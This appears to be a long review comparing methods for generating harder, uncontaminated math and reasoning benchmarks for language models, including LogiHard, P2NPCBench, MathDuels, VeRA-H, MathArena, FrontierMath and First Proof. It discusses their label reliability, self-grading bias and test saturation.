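In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) harden multiple-choice questions by changing only the options. Their method, LogiHard, turns the four original options into statements I to IV and builds new options from them. If the original answer was II, a program treats II as true and the other three as false, then works out which new options are correct.

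| New option | Label |
|---|---|
| II or IV | Correct |
| Not III | Correct |
| Not III and not IV | Correct |
| Only IV | Wrong |
| I or III | Wrong |
| None of the statements | Wrong |

The solver has to select all the correct options and no others. The easiest questions use only options like "only IV". Harder ones add "or", then "not", then combinations such as "not III and not IV".

The questions come from examinations such as the LSAT and the Chinese civil service exam. The researchers transformed 539 of them and tested twelve models. The models scored between 51.7% and 74.2% on difficult questions in their original form. On difficult recombined questions, they scored between 5.0% and 38.3%, while 30 graduate-level volunteers averaged 79.5%.

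The comparison with people is rough. The volunteers all answered the same 30 questions, but the models took an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the previous answers. Two models could therefore face quite different questions.

Some of the fall also comes from the scoring. A typical recombined question has six options, and one misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judges each option correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. The models scored 31.2% when one option was correct and 12.4% when several were. In 58.3% of responses, they stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though they had recognised others in their working. Stopping early is a weakness, but it has more to do with completeness than with logic.

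LogiHard's labels are consistent with the original answer key, but the key doesn't always justify them. In one question, a scholar notes that ethnic groups who avoid tobacco and alcohol die younger than others, and concludes that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. Statement II is that these groups have a very unhealthy diet, and statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of two deadly cancers. Both challenge the scholar's conclusion, but the original question had one best answer, II.

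The program therefore treats III as false and labels "not III and not IV" as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that option because III does challenge the conclusion. Liu and colleagues agree that it does, yet they present Claude's answer as a typical failure to combine statements.

The same problem arises when a statement merely doesn't follow from the premises. In another example, the premises say that if Zhang gets a job, an overseas project will suffer. Statement II says that if the project suffers, Zhang got the job. Neither II nor its negation follows from the premises, so "not II" is correct only if the reader takes it to mean "II is not a valid conclusion".

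Recombination also doesn't remove the benefit of having seen the original question. A model that has memorized that II was right can derive the truth value of all four statements, which is all the program uses, and then only has to apply "or" and "not". This contradicts the paper's argument that remembering the original answer is useless because it no longer appears as an option.

LogiHard mostly adds bookkeeping, along with some confusing wording. The volunteers' high score suggests that people can usually work out what the options mean, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole fall in scores. An audit of the labels would show how much of the fall is due to ambiguity.

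### The same computation in disguise

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) changes the story of a problem while keeping the computation the same. Its benchmark, P2NPCBench, has 12 families of programming problems. Each family pairs an NP-complete problem with a similar one in P, such as colouring a network with three colours and colouring it with two. Models must write a Python program that passes every test case.

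A textbook version is easy to recognise, so the method rewrites it in rounds.

1. A panel of four models tries to solve the current version.
2. A judge identifies the shortcut that the successful models used.
3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a new version that hides the shortcut.
4. Automatic checks run a trusted solver on the examples, confirm that the limits on the input are unchanged, and look for words that give the problem away. A model outside the panel must also be able to solve the new version.
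5. The judge scores the new version for clarity and faithfulness, and the next round begins.

The process stops when every panel model that solved the original problem fails on the rewritten one, or after ten rounds. One tactic is to state limits indirectly, so that the reader has to derive them. Another is to make an easy problem look as if it needs advanced methods. The resulting problems average 378 words.

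Twelve models then attempted the originals and the final versions. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems in P, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete ones. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that models partly rely on recognising standard wording, and the size of some drops supports this. On the P version of one family, which asks for groups of overlapping or non-overlapping intervals, accuracy fell by 52.3 points from 99.0% after rewriting.

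The disguise has less effect on the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all the rewritten problems, including those from earlier rounds, it still scored 94.4% on P problems and 68.4% on NP-complete problems. Most of its headroom therefore comes from the NP-complete problems, which were already harder before they were rewritten.

The labels are unusually reliable because the trusted solver never changes. At least two of the researchers checked every reference answer, and there are only 24 solvers to maintain. The main risk is that a rewrite may change what the problem asks for. Three annotators compared 480 rewrites with their originals and found 20 of them (4.2%) unfaithful. The team removed those 20 but didn't check the other rewrites. If those have the same error rate, about 70 unfaithful problems would remain among the 2,114, which is too few to account for drops of 20 to 30 points.

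A more serious concern is what counts as a failure. On NP-complete problems, crashes caused 44.1% of failed test cases. Nearly half of those crashes, or about a fifth of all failed cases, came from malformed code, such as programs cut off before the end. Giving the programs ten times as long to run raised average accuracy only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so slow programs weren't the main problem. But the limit of 32,768 tokens on each response could have cut some programs short, and the researchers report no test with a higher limit.

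P2NPCBench deliberately adds confusing wording. Understanding a confusing request is a useful skill, since customers rarely say which textbook problem matches their own. But nobody tested how well people solve the rewritten problems, so we can't tell whether the wording exposes a weakness specific to models or would mislead anyone. The method also selects versions that the panel failed, and some of the twelve tested models are closely related to models on the panel. Part of the fall in scores may therefore be specific to those model families.

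### Models that write problems for each other

In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each model writes problems for all the others. The idea comes from a 1535 contest in which the mathematicians Tartaglia and Fior each set the other thirty problems. Each of the nineteen models wrote thirty problems in three stages. The model first writes its own instructions for creating a hard problem in a given field, then follows them to produce a problem and an answer, and finally rewrites the problem to make it harder.

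Xu and colleagues tested what each stage adds by having the four best authors write problems with one, two or all three stages. Solvers' answers were wrong 5.1% of the time when the authors wrote problems directly, 9.5% when they first wrote their own instructions, and 25.0% when the final rewrite was added. Letting the solvers run code lowered the 25.0% error rate only to 21.1%, which suggests that the problems mostly require reasoning. The evidence is indirect, though, because code wouldn't help with a faulty problem either.

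MathDuels rates solvers and problems on one scale. If a solver has ability s and a problem has difficulty d, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. A statistical fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. A model's author rating is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote, and its overall rating is the average of its author and solver ratings.

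GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems and came first overall, with a rating of 1,919 to GPT-5.4's 1,870. The error ranges of the two ratings overlap.

An author could try to earn a high rating by writing impossible problems or giving wrong answers. Whenever a solver's answer differs from the author's, a judge, GPT-5.4, checks whether the problem has a single clear answer. If it doesn't, nobody gets credit for it. If it does, the judge picks the correct answer from those submitted. An author who gave the wrong answer can still get credit for the problem, but no more than its average credit for the problems it answered correctly.

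These rules are necessary because models can write good problems that they can't solve. For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem whose answer is the number of subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two members differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing lamps from a ring of twelve so that any two are at least three places apart. Kimi's answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which a short program could have found by checking all 4,096 subsets.

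The judge excluded only 11 of the 570 problems. To check its decisions, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the judging for 414 problems, and the two judges agreed on whether to keep or exclude 97.5% of them. This doesn't show that they exclude the same problems, because two judges who keep almost every problem can agree that often even if they exclude different ones. They disagreed on about ten problems, nearly as many as the first judge excluded from all 570.

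MathDuels also can't reliably label a problem that is too hard for all its participants. The judge can choose only from the submitted answers, so it can't correct the label if neither the author nor any solver has found the right one. And if every solver makes the same mistake as the author, the problem is never sent to the judge.

Such problems are rare so far. Despite the rewriting stage, 39% of the valid problems were solved by every solver. The harder ones often have a short statement and a hidden structure. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote a problem about counting the ways to colour the corners of a 12-sided polygon under several conditions, with rotations and reflections counted as the same, and 11 of the 19 models solved it. GPT-5.2 also wrote a technical topology question that looked more intimidating, but 17 models solved it because a standard method applies once the solver recognises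 it.

### Exploring with code

Code2Math, which rejects rewrites that only add tedious calculation, also relies on models for its labels. But it uses code to look for new problems, which MathDuels normally doesn't, and it can try up to 20 times per seed.

Guo and colleagues examined 646 pieces of code from runs with Gemini 3 Pro. About 34% checked results or unusual cases, while 43% searched for constructions, counterexamples or suitable numbers. For instance, a program can list small arrangements until a pattern appears, and the system can then generate a problem about the general case. Unlike VeRA-H's answer programs, which must compute the final answer, this code only has to help find a promising question.

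Gemini 3 Pro failed an average of 1.6 times for each usable question it produced, and Kimi K2 Thinking failed 6.6 times. Most of Kimi's failures were flawed problems or solutions, while Gemini's were more often sound problems that weren't hard enough.

The effect on strong models was small. GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved 70% of the seeds and between 61% and 70% of the new problems, depending on which model had written them. The comparison is inexact because the 70% appears to cover all 100 seeds, while each model that wrote problems produced only 74 to 98 that passed the final check. If the missing problems came from harder seeds, the true drop in accuracy is larger.

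In a separate analysis of problems that people had confirmed as valid, GPT-5.2 failed 37.3% of the new versions whose seeds it had solved. This figure leaves out new versions that the model solved after failing their seeds. The overall fall was at most nine points, which suggests that there were many of those.

The final check used GPT-5.2 as a judge, and a mathematics postgraduate agreed that 126 of 127 problems it had accepted were valid. This is encouraging evidence that labels can be reliable without a program to compute the answers, although the people who did the checking also co-wrote the paper.

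Judging difficulty is harder, as an example based on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows. In both the original problem and the new one, n different lines must cover all points whose coordinates are positive whole numbers adding up to at most n + 1. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0, and the original problem is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. The new problem is to find the largest n for which the points can be covered with no two lines parallel.

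The system's difficulty judge rated this change "exemplary", partly because the new question no longer mentions the three special directions. But someone who knows the original result can answer it in two sentences. At most three lines can be sunny, and at most three can be non-sunny, because each special direction can be used only once. So n can't exceed 6, and six lines are enough. The new problem may well be harder for someone who doesn't know the original result, but a model that has seen the Olympiad solution already has most of the answer.

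### Aiming at known weaknesses

*Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (Fu, Heddaya and Tan, 2026) describes a method that starts from a model's mistakes. The researchers collected the MATH problems that Llama 3.3 70B got wrong on all five attempts. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed explanations for the errors, such as a weakness in modular arithmetic (calculation with remainders). Llama then wrote new problems on the suspected topics. Three stronger models supplied the answers, and people checked them and removed faulty problems.

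Overall, the new problems were no harder for Llama than the original MATH benchmark. Llama averaged 78.5% across ten sets of only 20 problems each, compared with 77% on MATH. It scored 90% or 95% on six of the sets, and its lowest score was 45%, on modular arithmetic and divisibility.

If Llama's true rate on every set were 77%, there would be only about a 2% chance of any of the ten coming out as low as 45%, so that result is probably not just bad luck. The method seems to have found one real weakness and several false ones.

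Knowing which topic a model fails on doesn't explain why it fails, either. Fu and colleagues note that Llama might have struggled with the wording, the length of the working or a secondary skill that the problems also needed. The method therefore doesn't control whether a new problem requires more reasoning, requires more calculation or is just more confusing. It is also better suited to finding one model's weaknesses than to comparing several models, since a test aimed at Llama's weak topics could make a model with different weaknesses look stronger than it is.

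### The methods compared

The methods with the most reliable labels mostly add calculation or confusing wording, because an existing solver or answer key still works for the harder problem. Adding a new idea usually changes what has to be computed, so the old label no longer applies. MathDuels and Code2Math add the most reasoning, but both need models to decide which answers are right.

| Method | Source of difficulty | Source of the label | Human work | Main failure | Mostly adds |
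|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger puzzles, as in BeyondBench | Size | A solver | Writing each generator and solver once | Puzzles with no solution or with answers too long to write | Calculation |
| LogiHard | Combined answer options | The original answer key | Little beyond the original exam | Treats a weaker answer as a false statement | Calculation, some confusing wording |
| P2NPCBench | Misleading stories | An unchanged solver | Checking 24 solvers and a sample of rewrites | Rewrites that change the task, and failures caused by broken code | Confusing wording |
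| MathDuels | Competition between authors | The author's answer or a judge's choice | Almost none | Many easy problems, and no reliable label if every participant is wrong | Reasoning |
| Code2Math | A hidden idea found by exploration | A model's solution, checked by other models | Auditing a sample | A new problem may follow easily from its seed | Reasoning |
| Error analysis by Fu and colleagues | Topics that one model failed | Agreement between models, with manual checks | Filtering problems and checking answers | The topic may not be the cause of the failures | No consistent type |
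| VeRA-H | A changed computation | A new answer program | Expert audit | The program may not match the question | Calculation, sometimes reasoning |

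## Do generated tests rank models fairly, and can they wear out?

GPT-5 wrote the hardened problems in VeRA-H, judged their labels, and picked the hardest candidates for H Pro. It was also one of the 16 models tested, which Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation. The table compares GPT-5's scores on the raw pools with those of GPT-5.1 (also from OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro and the whole group.

| Source and set | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of 16 |
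|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond-AIME, seeds | 68.0% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| Beyond-AIME, H | 77.6% | 77.3% | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Beyond-AIME, H Pro | 70.6% | 75.2% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| AIME-2024-II, seeds | 88.6% | 94.3% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| AIME-2024-II, H | 82.3% | 90.9% | 74.6% | 67.8% |
| AIME-2024-II, H Pro | 78.6% | 74.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% |
| Older AIME, seeds | 94.5% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
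| Older AIME, H | 77.4% | 78.4% | 74.7% | 73.6% |

On Beyond-AIME, GPT-5 scored 9.6 points higher on the hardened versions than on the seeds, the largest gain of any model, while the average hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.4 points lower on the hardened versions, falling from above GPT-5 to below it. GPT-5 also came first on AIME-2024-II H Pro, after tying for eighth on the seeds.

### Did GPT-5 benefit from writing the test?

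GPT-5 may have an advantage because it gets credit for a wrong answer if it misreads its own question in the same way when it writes the answer program and when it takes the test. Results on the older AIME problems show little sign of this. Experts rejected 21% of those hardened candidates at first, so GPT-5 had many chances to repeat a mistake, but its score fell by 17.1 points, about as much as the average. On AIME-2024-II H Pro, repairs changed three of the 14 problems, and no model, including GPT-5, had matched the labels those three had before the repair.

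No model solved those three problems after the repair either, so the highest possible score was 11 out of 14, or 78.6%. GPT-5 got that score, so it solved the other 11 problems on every attempt.

The judge is a more likely source of bias, because it discards problems whose answers it can't confirm. Suppose GPT-5 and a rival can each solve 60 of 100 candidates, including 50 that both can solve. If the judge keeps every problem GPT-5 can solve and half of the others, 80 problems remain. GPT-5 solves 60 of them (75%) and the rival solves 55 (69%), although the two are equally good. An expert audit of the remaining problems wouldn't remove this bias, because they could all be sound.

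GPT-5 may also be good at the long calculations that hardening tends to add. GPT-5.1 gained 5.7 points on hardened Beyond-AIME, but it comes from the same developer and may behave similarly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a better comparison. It gained 6.5 points on problems that another company's model wrote, so a model can gain that much on problems it didn't write.

Chance could explain some of the results too. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.1 on AIME-2024-II H Pro is three answers out of 70. On Beyond-AIME, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro shifted by 14 points, about twice its standard error if the problems are treated as independent. That would normally be borderline evidence, but it is weaker here because this pair stands out among the many possible pairs of 16 models.

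GPT-5 probably had some advantage on Beyond-AIME, but its size is unknown. Cheng and colleagues tried other teachers for the fresh versions but not for the hardened ones. Repeating the hardening with a Gemini or Claude model as both teacher and judge would show whether the lead shifts to the model that writes the problems.

### Models on their own tests

Experiments designed to measure this kind of bias have found it. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and take both their own and one another's. They then divided each model's score by the group average. In mathematics, this ratio was on average 0.103 higher on a model's own test than on a human-made benchmark. If the group average is 50%, that is about 5 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-5 on hardened Beyond-AIME gives 0.15.

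Wrong labels were the main cause. The author's ratio rose by 0.092 when models labelled human-written questions, compared with 0.025 from the choice of topics and 0.021 from the wording. Yuan and colleagues measured these effects separately, so they add up to more than the total. VeRA's answer programs and expert audit should remove much of the label effect. But Cheng and colleagues publish each model's hardened scores only for the raw pools, so nobody outside the team can check how GPT-5's Beyond-AIME result changed after the audit.

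A model that writes the test has a further advantage if it also marks the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and translate them into English. Each model ranked itself first when it marked the translations of its own texts. Claude placed itself 0.55 of a rank higher, on average, than the other two models placed it. That difference fell to 0.09 when an independent scoring program marked the translations. Mathematics answers depend less on a marker's preferences, and VeRA compares them with a computed label.

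The simplest remedy is to leave a model's own problems out of its score, as Xu and colleagues do in MathDuels, where every model both writes and solves problems. VeRA could do the same if several models each wrote a share of the problems. A model might still benefit from problems written by a related model from the same company. Yuan and colleagues also had models reword one another's questions and check one another's labels, and gave less weight to the more biased tests. The correlation between results on the generated tests and on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

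### Learning the family

A generator makes memorised answers useless, but a model can still learn the pattern behind them. In the new versions of the triangle problem, the answer is always six times the product of the two radii. After training on a thousand versions, a model could apply this formula to the numbers in the question and get every new version right without knowing any geometry.

This is a practical concern because the specifications can also produce labelled training data, as Cheng and colleagues point out. They describe two ways to keep training and test material apart. A tester can hold out draws, so that the model is tested on new numbers in a family it has trained on, or hold out whole families, so that the computation is new as well. A high score on held-out draws shows that the model has learned those families, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on other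 problems.

Training a model on a family of problems can greatly raise its scores on that family. Sun and colleagues trained a Qwen model on generated zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who owns which pet. The model started at 30% and gained 61 points on new puzzles of the same difficulty and 53 points on harder ones. A developer who trained on a test's families could move a weak model to the top of the ranking even if the training data contained none of the test questions.

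The gains can disappear when the method has to change. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to find the rank of a matrix. Its accuracy rose by 56 points on familiar problems but fell from 70% to 40% on problems that called for a different method.

Training on more families of problems transfers better to unseen families. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (*RLVE*, 2025) wrote 400 problem generators by hand and set aside 50 of them for testing, with 50 problems from each. They trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining families. Each increase improved results on the test families. A single family could already supply unlimited problems, so variety mattered more than the number of problems.

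When Zeng and colleagues used all 400 families to train a model that had stopped improving, its average score on six outside benchmarks rose by 3.4 points. Continuing its original training added only 0.5 points and used over three times as much computing power. Training on generated problems can therefore build real ability, and testers shouldn't treat every gain from it as cheating. Rankings are still unfair when one model has trained on the families in the test and the others haven't.

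Holding out whole families is a stricter test, but how strict depends on how much they differ from the families used in training. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model short programs that turn one string of digits into another. Given an output, the model had to work backwards to find two different inputs that produce it. After training on 18 programs, it scored about 90% on six it had never seen. All of these programs kept the string the same length. On unseen programs that changed the length, the model scored 6%. It often stopped reasoning backwards through the program and tried strings one after another until it ran out of space.

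Both results come from held-out families, and reporting only the first would make the model look far more adaptable than it is. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) found a similar divide in a tiny network, not a language model, that solves Sudoku-like puzzles. Given a symbolic description of the rules, the network solved 99% of puzzles that combined familiar rules in a new way. On some new rules, however, the description made it do worse than a network given no information about the rules.

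Transfer between subjects is just as uneven. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of more than 100 task generators, reports that training on algorithmic tasks also improved mathematics. In *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual tasks, training on geometry made models worse at some other categories. Families built from AIME problems share many theorems and tricks, so testing on a few held-out families would be a fairly easy test of transfer.

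Test families also wear out without any special training, as models learn to do the underlying computation reliably. In Akhtar and colleagues' survey, templated benchmarks were no less saturated than others, which is consistent with this.

### Comparing scores from different draws

Two versions of a problem can differ a lot in difficulty, as the chip problem on a 1 × 2 grid and the colouring problem on a 12-sided polygon showed. If two laboratories test their models on different draws of questions, the model that gets the easier questions may score higher.

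Suppose a test has 30 families, and a model can solve every version of 20 of them but only half the versions of each of the other 10. Its true average is 83%. If the tester draws one random version per family, the score has a standard error of 5.3 points from sampling alone. If two such models are tested on separate draws, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.5 points.

Asking each question five times wouldn't help, because this model fails the hard versions every time. Asking five different versions once each also takes 150 answers, but it reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. Cheng and colleagues used one or two versions per competition problem and five attempts at each. More versions and fewer repeats would have been better for the same number of answers, since new versions take almost no effort to generate. However, extra versions can't make up for a small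 number of seeds.

Giving every model the same questions removes much of the luck from their ranking, because a hard version then lowers everyone's score. A computer that starts from the same number always makes the same random choices. VeRA calculates this number from identifiers for the seed problem, the generator and the draw. Two laboratories with the same specification will therefore get identical questions if they both request draw 7.

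But a draw that everyone reuses becomes a fixed benchmark again, and its questions can leak. A tester could keep the draw numbers secret until all the models have finished, then publish them so others can check the results. Later models would need a new draw, and ideally the tester would run the older models on it too.

When that is too expensive, a reference model can link the two tests. Xu and colleagues fix the solving rating of Grok 4.1 Fast at 1,500 in every run of MathDuels and measure the other models against it. This corrects for the new problems being harder overall, but if they happen to suit Grok, every other model's rating drops. The rankings are also quite uncertain. With 30 problems per author, a model's possible positions spanned an average of five places out of 19.

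### VeRA's reporting protocol

Cheng and colleagues recommend that anyone who turns a benchmark into specifications should:

1. report accuracy on the seeds and on fresh versions together;
2. add a measure of robustness, such as the change in score, the share of solved seeds whose fresh versions the model also solves, or the correlation between the two rankings;
3. include control benchmarks, such as GSM8K and Beyond-AIME;
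4. report accuracy on the Verified H Pro set when the seeds are saturated;
5. document any training on the families, and hold out new draws or whole families.

The first three steps are a good defence against familiarity, although in step 2 the change in score is more informative than the correlation between rankings. That correlation was 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.81 on AIME 2024, which makes GSM8K look less robust even though its average score barely changed. All 16 models scored within 2 points of one another on the GSM8K seeds, so small random differences were enough to reorder them. The controls will need replacing, since Beyond-AIME works as a control only while few developers use it.

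Step 4 keeps most faulty problems out of the reported scores. Step 5 deals with training on the families, but only if developers disclose what they trained on, and outsiders usually can't check. It also doesn't specify how different a held-out family should be, and in Pang and Wang's experiment the result was 90% or 6% depending on that difference.

The protocol has no safeguard against a teacher's advantage. It doesn't require a second teacher or exclude the teacher from the ranking, so GPT-5 could rank first on problems it wrote even if the test followed every step. It also doesn't require testers to use the same draws, state how many they used, or give an error margin that reflects the choice of problems. The specifications already record the version and draw number of every question, so publishing those would take little extra work.

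## What do new contests, expert-written problems and open problems offer instead?

Testers can get new problems from people instead of generating them. They can use problems from new contests, commission private problems from experts, have mathematicians grade proofs of unpublished results, or ask for machine-checked proofs for unsolved problems. The table compares a recent test of each kind.

| Test | Best score | Supply of new problems | Main cost | Checking |
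|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026, run by MathArena | 97% | One contest a year | Model fees, under $10 per model and contest in 2025 | A program, using the official answers |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Weeks of expert work per problem | Writing and auditing the problems | A program, using the author's answers |
| First Proof, second set | 6 or 7 out of 10 | Unpublished results | Thirty referees for four systems | Expert judgement |
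| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% at launch | A fixed list of 68 open problems | Model fees, up to about $20,000 per model | Lean |

### Contests as they appear

MathArena takes its problems from newly held contests. Balunovic and colleagues copy the problems from the official source and check them by hand for typing errors before testing models on them. The leaderboard flags models released after the contest, because their developers could have trained them on its problems.

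New contests make inexpensive benchmarks because their organisers have already written the problems and checked that they are original. Testing more than 50 models on seven contests in 2025 cost about $2,000, whereas Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions.

But organisers write these contests for students, so the problems don't get harder as models improve. MathArena therefore retires saturated tests and adds different kinds, as *Beyond Benchmarks* explains. Three of the new ones draw on papers recently posted to arXiv, a site where mathematicians share work before journals review it.

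ArXivMath has 103 questions from the first four months of 2026. A language model reads the abstracts of new papers and turns their results into questions with a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. It then checks that each question is clear, complete and impossible to answer from earlier work, and a member of the MathArena team reviews the questions that pass. The paper already gives the answer, so the team doesn't have to solve the problem. But an abstract can contain a mistake, so the answer may be wrong.

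GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on ArXivMath and GPT-5.4 scored 67.0%, so the test still has headroom. But with 103 questions, the 7.1-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points if the scores are independent, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two models. ArXivMath grows by about 26 questions a month, nearly as many as the AIME provides in a year.

BrokenArXiv tests whether models will claim to prove false statements. The method is like taking the theorem that every differentiable function is continuous, reversing it, and asking for a proof that every continuous function is differentiable. A judge model only has to decide whether the response claims to prove the statement, which is much easier than checking a proof.

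GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of these statements and the next-best model on 37.7%. But a model also passes by replying that it can't find a proof, so one that refused every request would score 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the model also does well on a test like ArXivMath.

The third test, ArXivLean, asks for Lean proofs of 41 theorems from new papers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both scored 17.1%, which is seven theorems.

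MathArena also enters models in proof contests, where the difficulty is finding graders. For the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest, a Hungarian competition for undergraduates, the official jury graded one set of solutions without knowing that a model had written them. For USAMO 2026, three models graded the proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, but the score after human review was 47.0%. GPT-5.4's grades for three models, including itself, were all within a point of the reviewed scores. A good model grader could make proof contests much cheaper to run, but human review was needed to identify which model graded accurately.

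### Private problems and their errors

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Only 12 of the 338 problems are public. Models may run Python while they work, and they submit each answer as a short piece of code. When the test appeared in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems.

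Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the tier's original 50 problems, and each author spent weeks turning a piece of research into a question that a program can mark, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 and removed five of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven of the 50 in Tier 4. OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, henry reports. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then reviewed them one by one.

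Experts had written and vetted all of these problems, so expert authorship doesn't guarantee correct labels. Faults were more common than among VeRA's hardened candidates, about a quarter of which failed their first audit, though FrontierMath's problems are much harder. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, and fewer still can check it if it is kept secret.

Besides wrong answers, problems can have faults in the question or the grading program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one of each, both found in January 2026. After Epoch AI fixed the grader and regraded the old answers, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 got credit for the problem.

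Errors like these can look like limits on what models can do. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used repeated runs to estimate what share of the problems AI models could solve. ChatGPT Agent, the strongest system in the analysis, solved 49% of them at least once in 16 runs. But a problem with a wrong reference answer looks the same as one that is too hard, because correct answers are always marked wrong. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 may have been faulty.

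Tier 4 was saturated little more than a year after its launch in July 2025, when the models tested had together solved only three of its problems. The total had risen to eight before a new round of tests that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and to 20 of the 48 private problems in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, henry reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's own score as 98%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems left after the revision.

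The corrections account for some of this rise. If the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had all been impossible to get right, no model could have scored more than 62% before June. The models must also have improved a great deal, since even the best scored well below that limit in March.

An AI developer may have access to a private test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems that Tier 4 had before the revision, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the other problems. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a leak would have produced the opposite pattern, so there is no sign that access helped. Outsiders still can't repeat the test, which is one of Balunovic and colleagues' objections to private benchmarks.

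A correct answer also doesn't show that the model did the work the problem's author intended. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote two Tier 4 problems that models solved early. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports Pantone's view that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to both were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have shortened the solution to another problem using a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was also Pantone's, but he found the model's solution close to his own.

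### Referees for unpublished results

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, asks for full proofs and has experts grade them. For its second set, in June 2026, ten researchers each contributed a problem that they had solved but not yet published. Every problem therefore had a known proof that no model could have accessed.

Four publicly available systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university groups had built on top of existing chatbots. Thirty mathematicians graded the systems' proofs. Howlett (2026) explains in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that they passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, the standard journals apply when they accept a paper with minor revisions.

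The best system came from a group at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It used ChatGPT, which could consult a "council" of models that included Claude and Gemini. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives its score as six out of ten, while Howlett gives six or seven because some proofs were borderline. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. With only ten problems, one borderline verdict changes a score by 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank systems this close together.

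Three of the problems were not solved by any system. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, told Castelvecchi that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea that completes the human proof, and sometimes had a sound approach but couldn't work out all the details. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from anything already published, but not necessarily harder. On another problem, a system succeeded with a method that the people who wrote it had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

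Experts also notice things that an answer program can't detect. Several systems solved one problem by adapting an earlier paper, and some of their proofs copied phrases from it line by line without citing it.

This kind of grading is slow and expensive. The referees met at Harvard for two days and reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three people reading each one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system. The ten problems are now public, so a model trained later may have seen them. First Proof also left out companies' unreleased models, so its results cover only models the public could use in spring 2026.

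### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. It needs neither a known answer nor a referee. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal.

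Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given and runs the proof through Lean again. This prevents a model from passing by redefining a term or adding an assumption.

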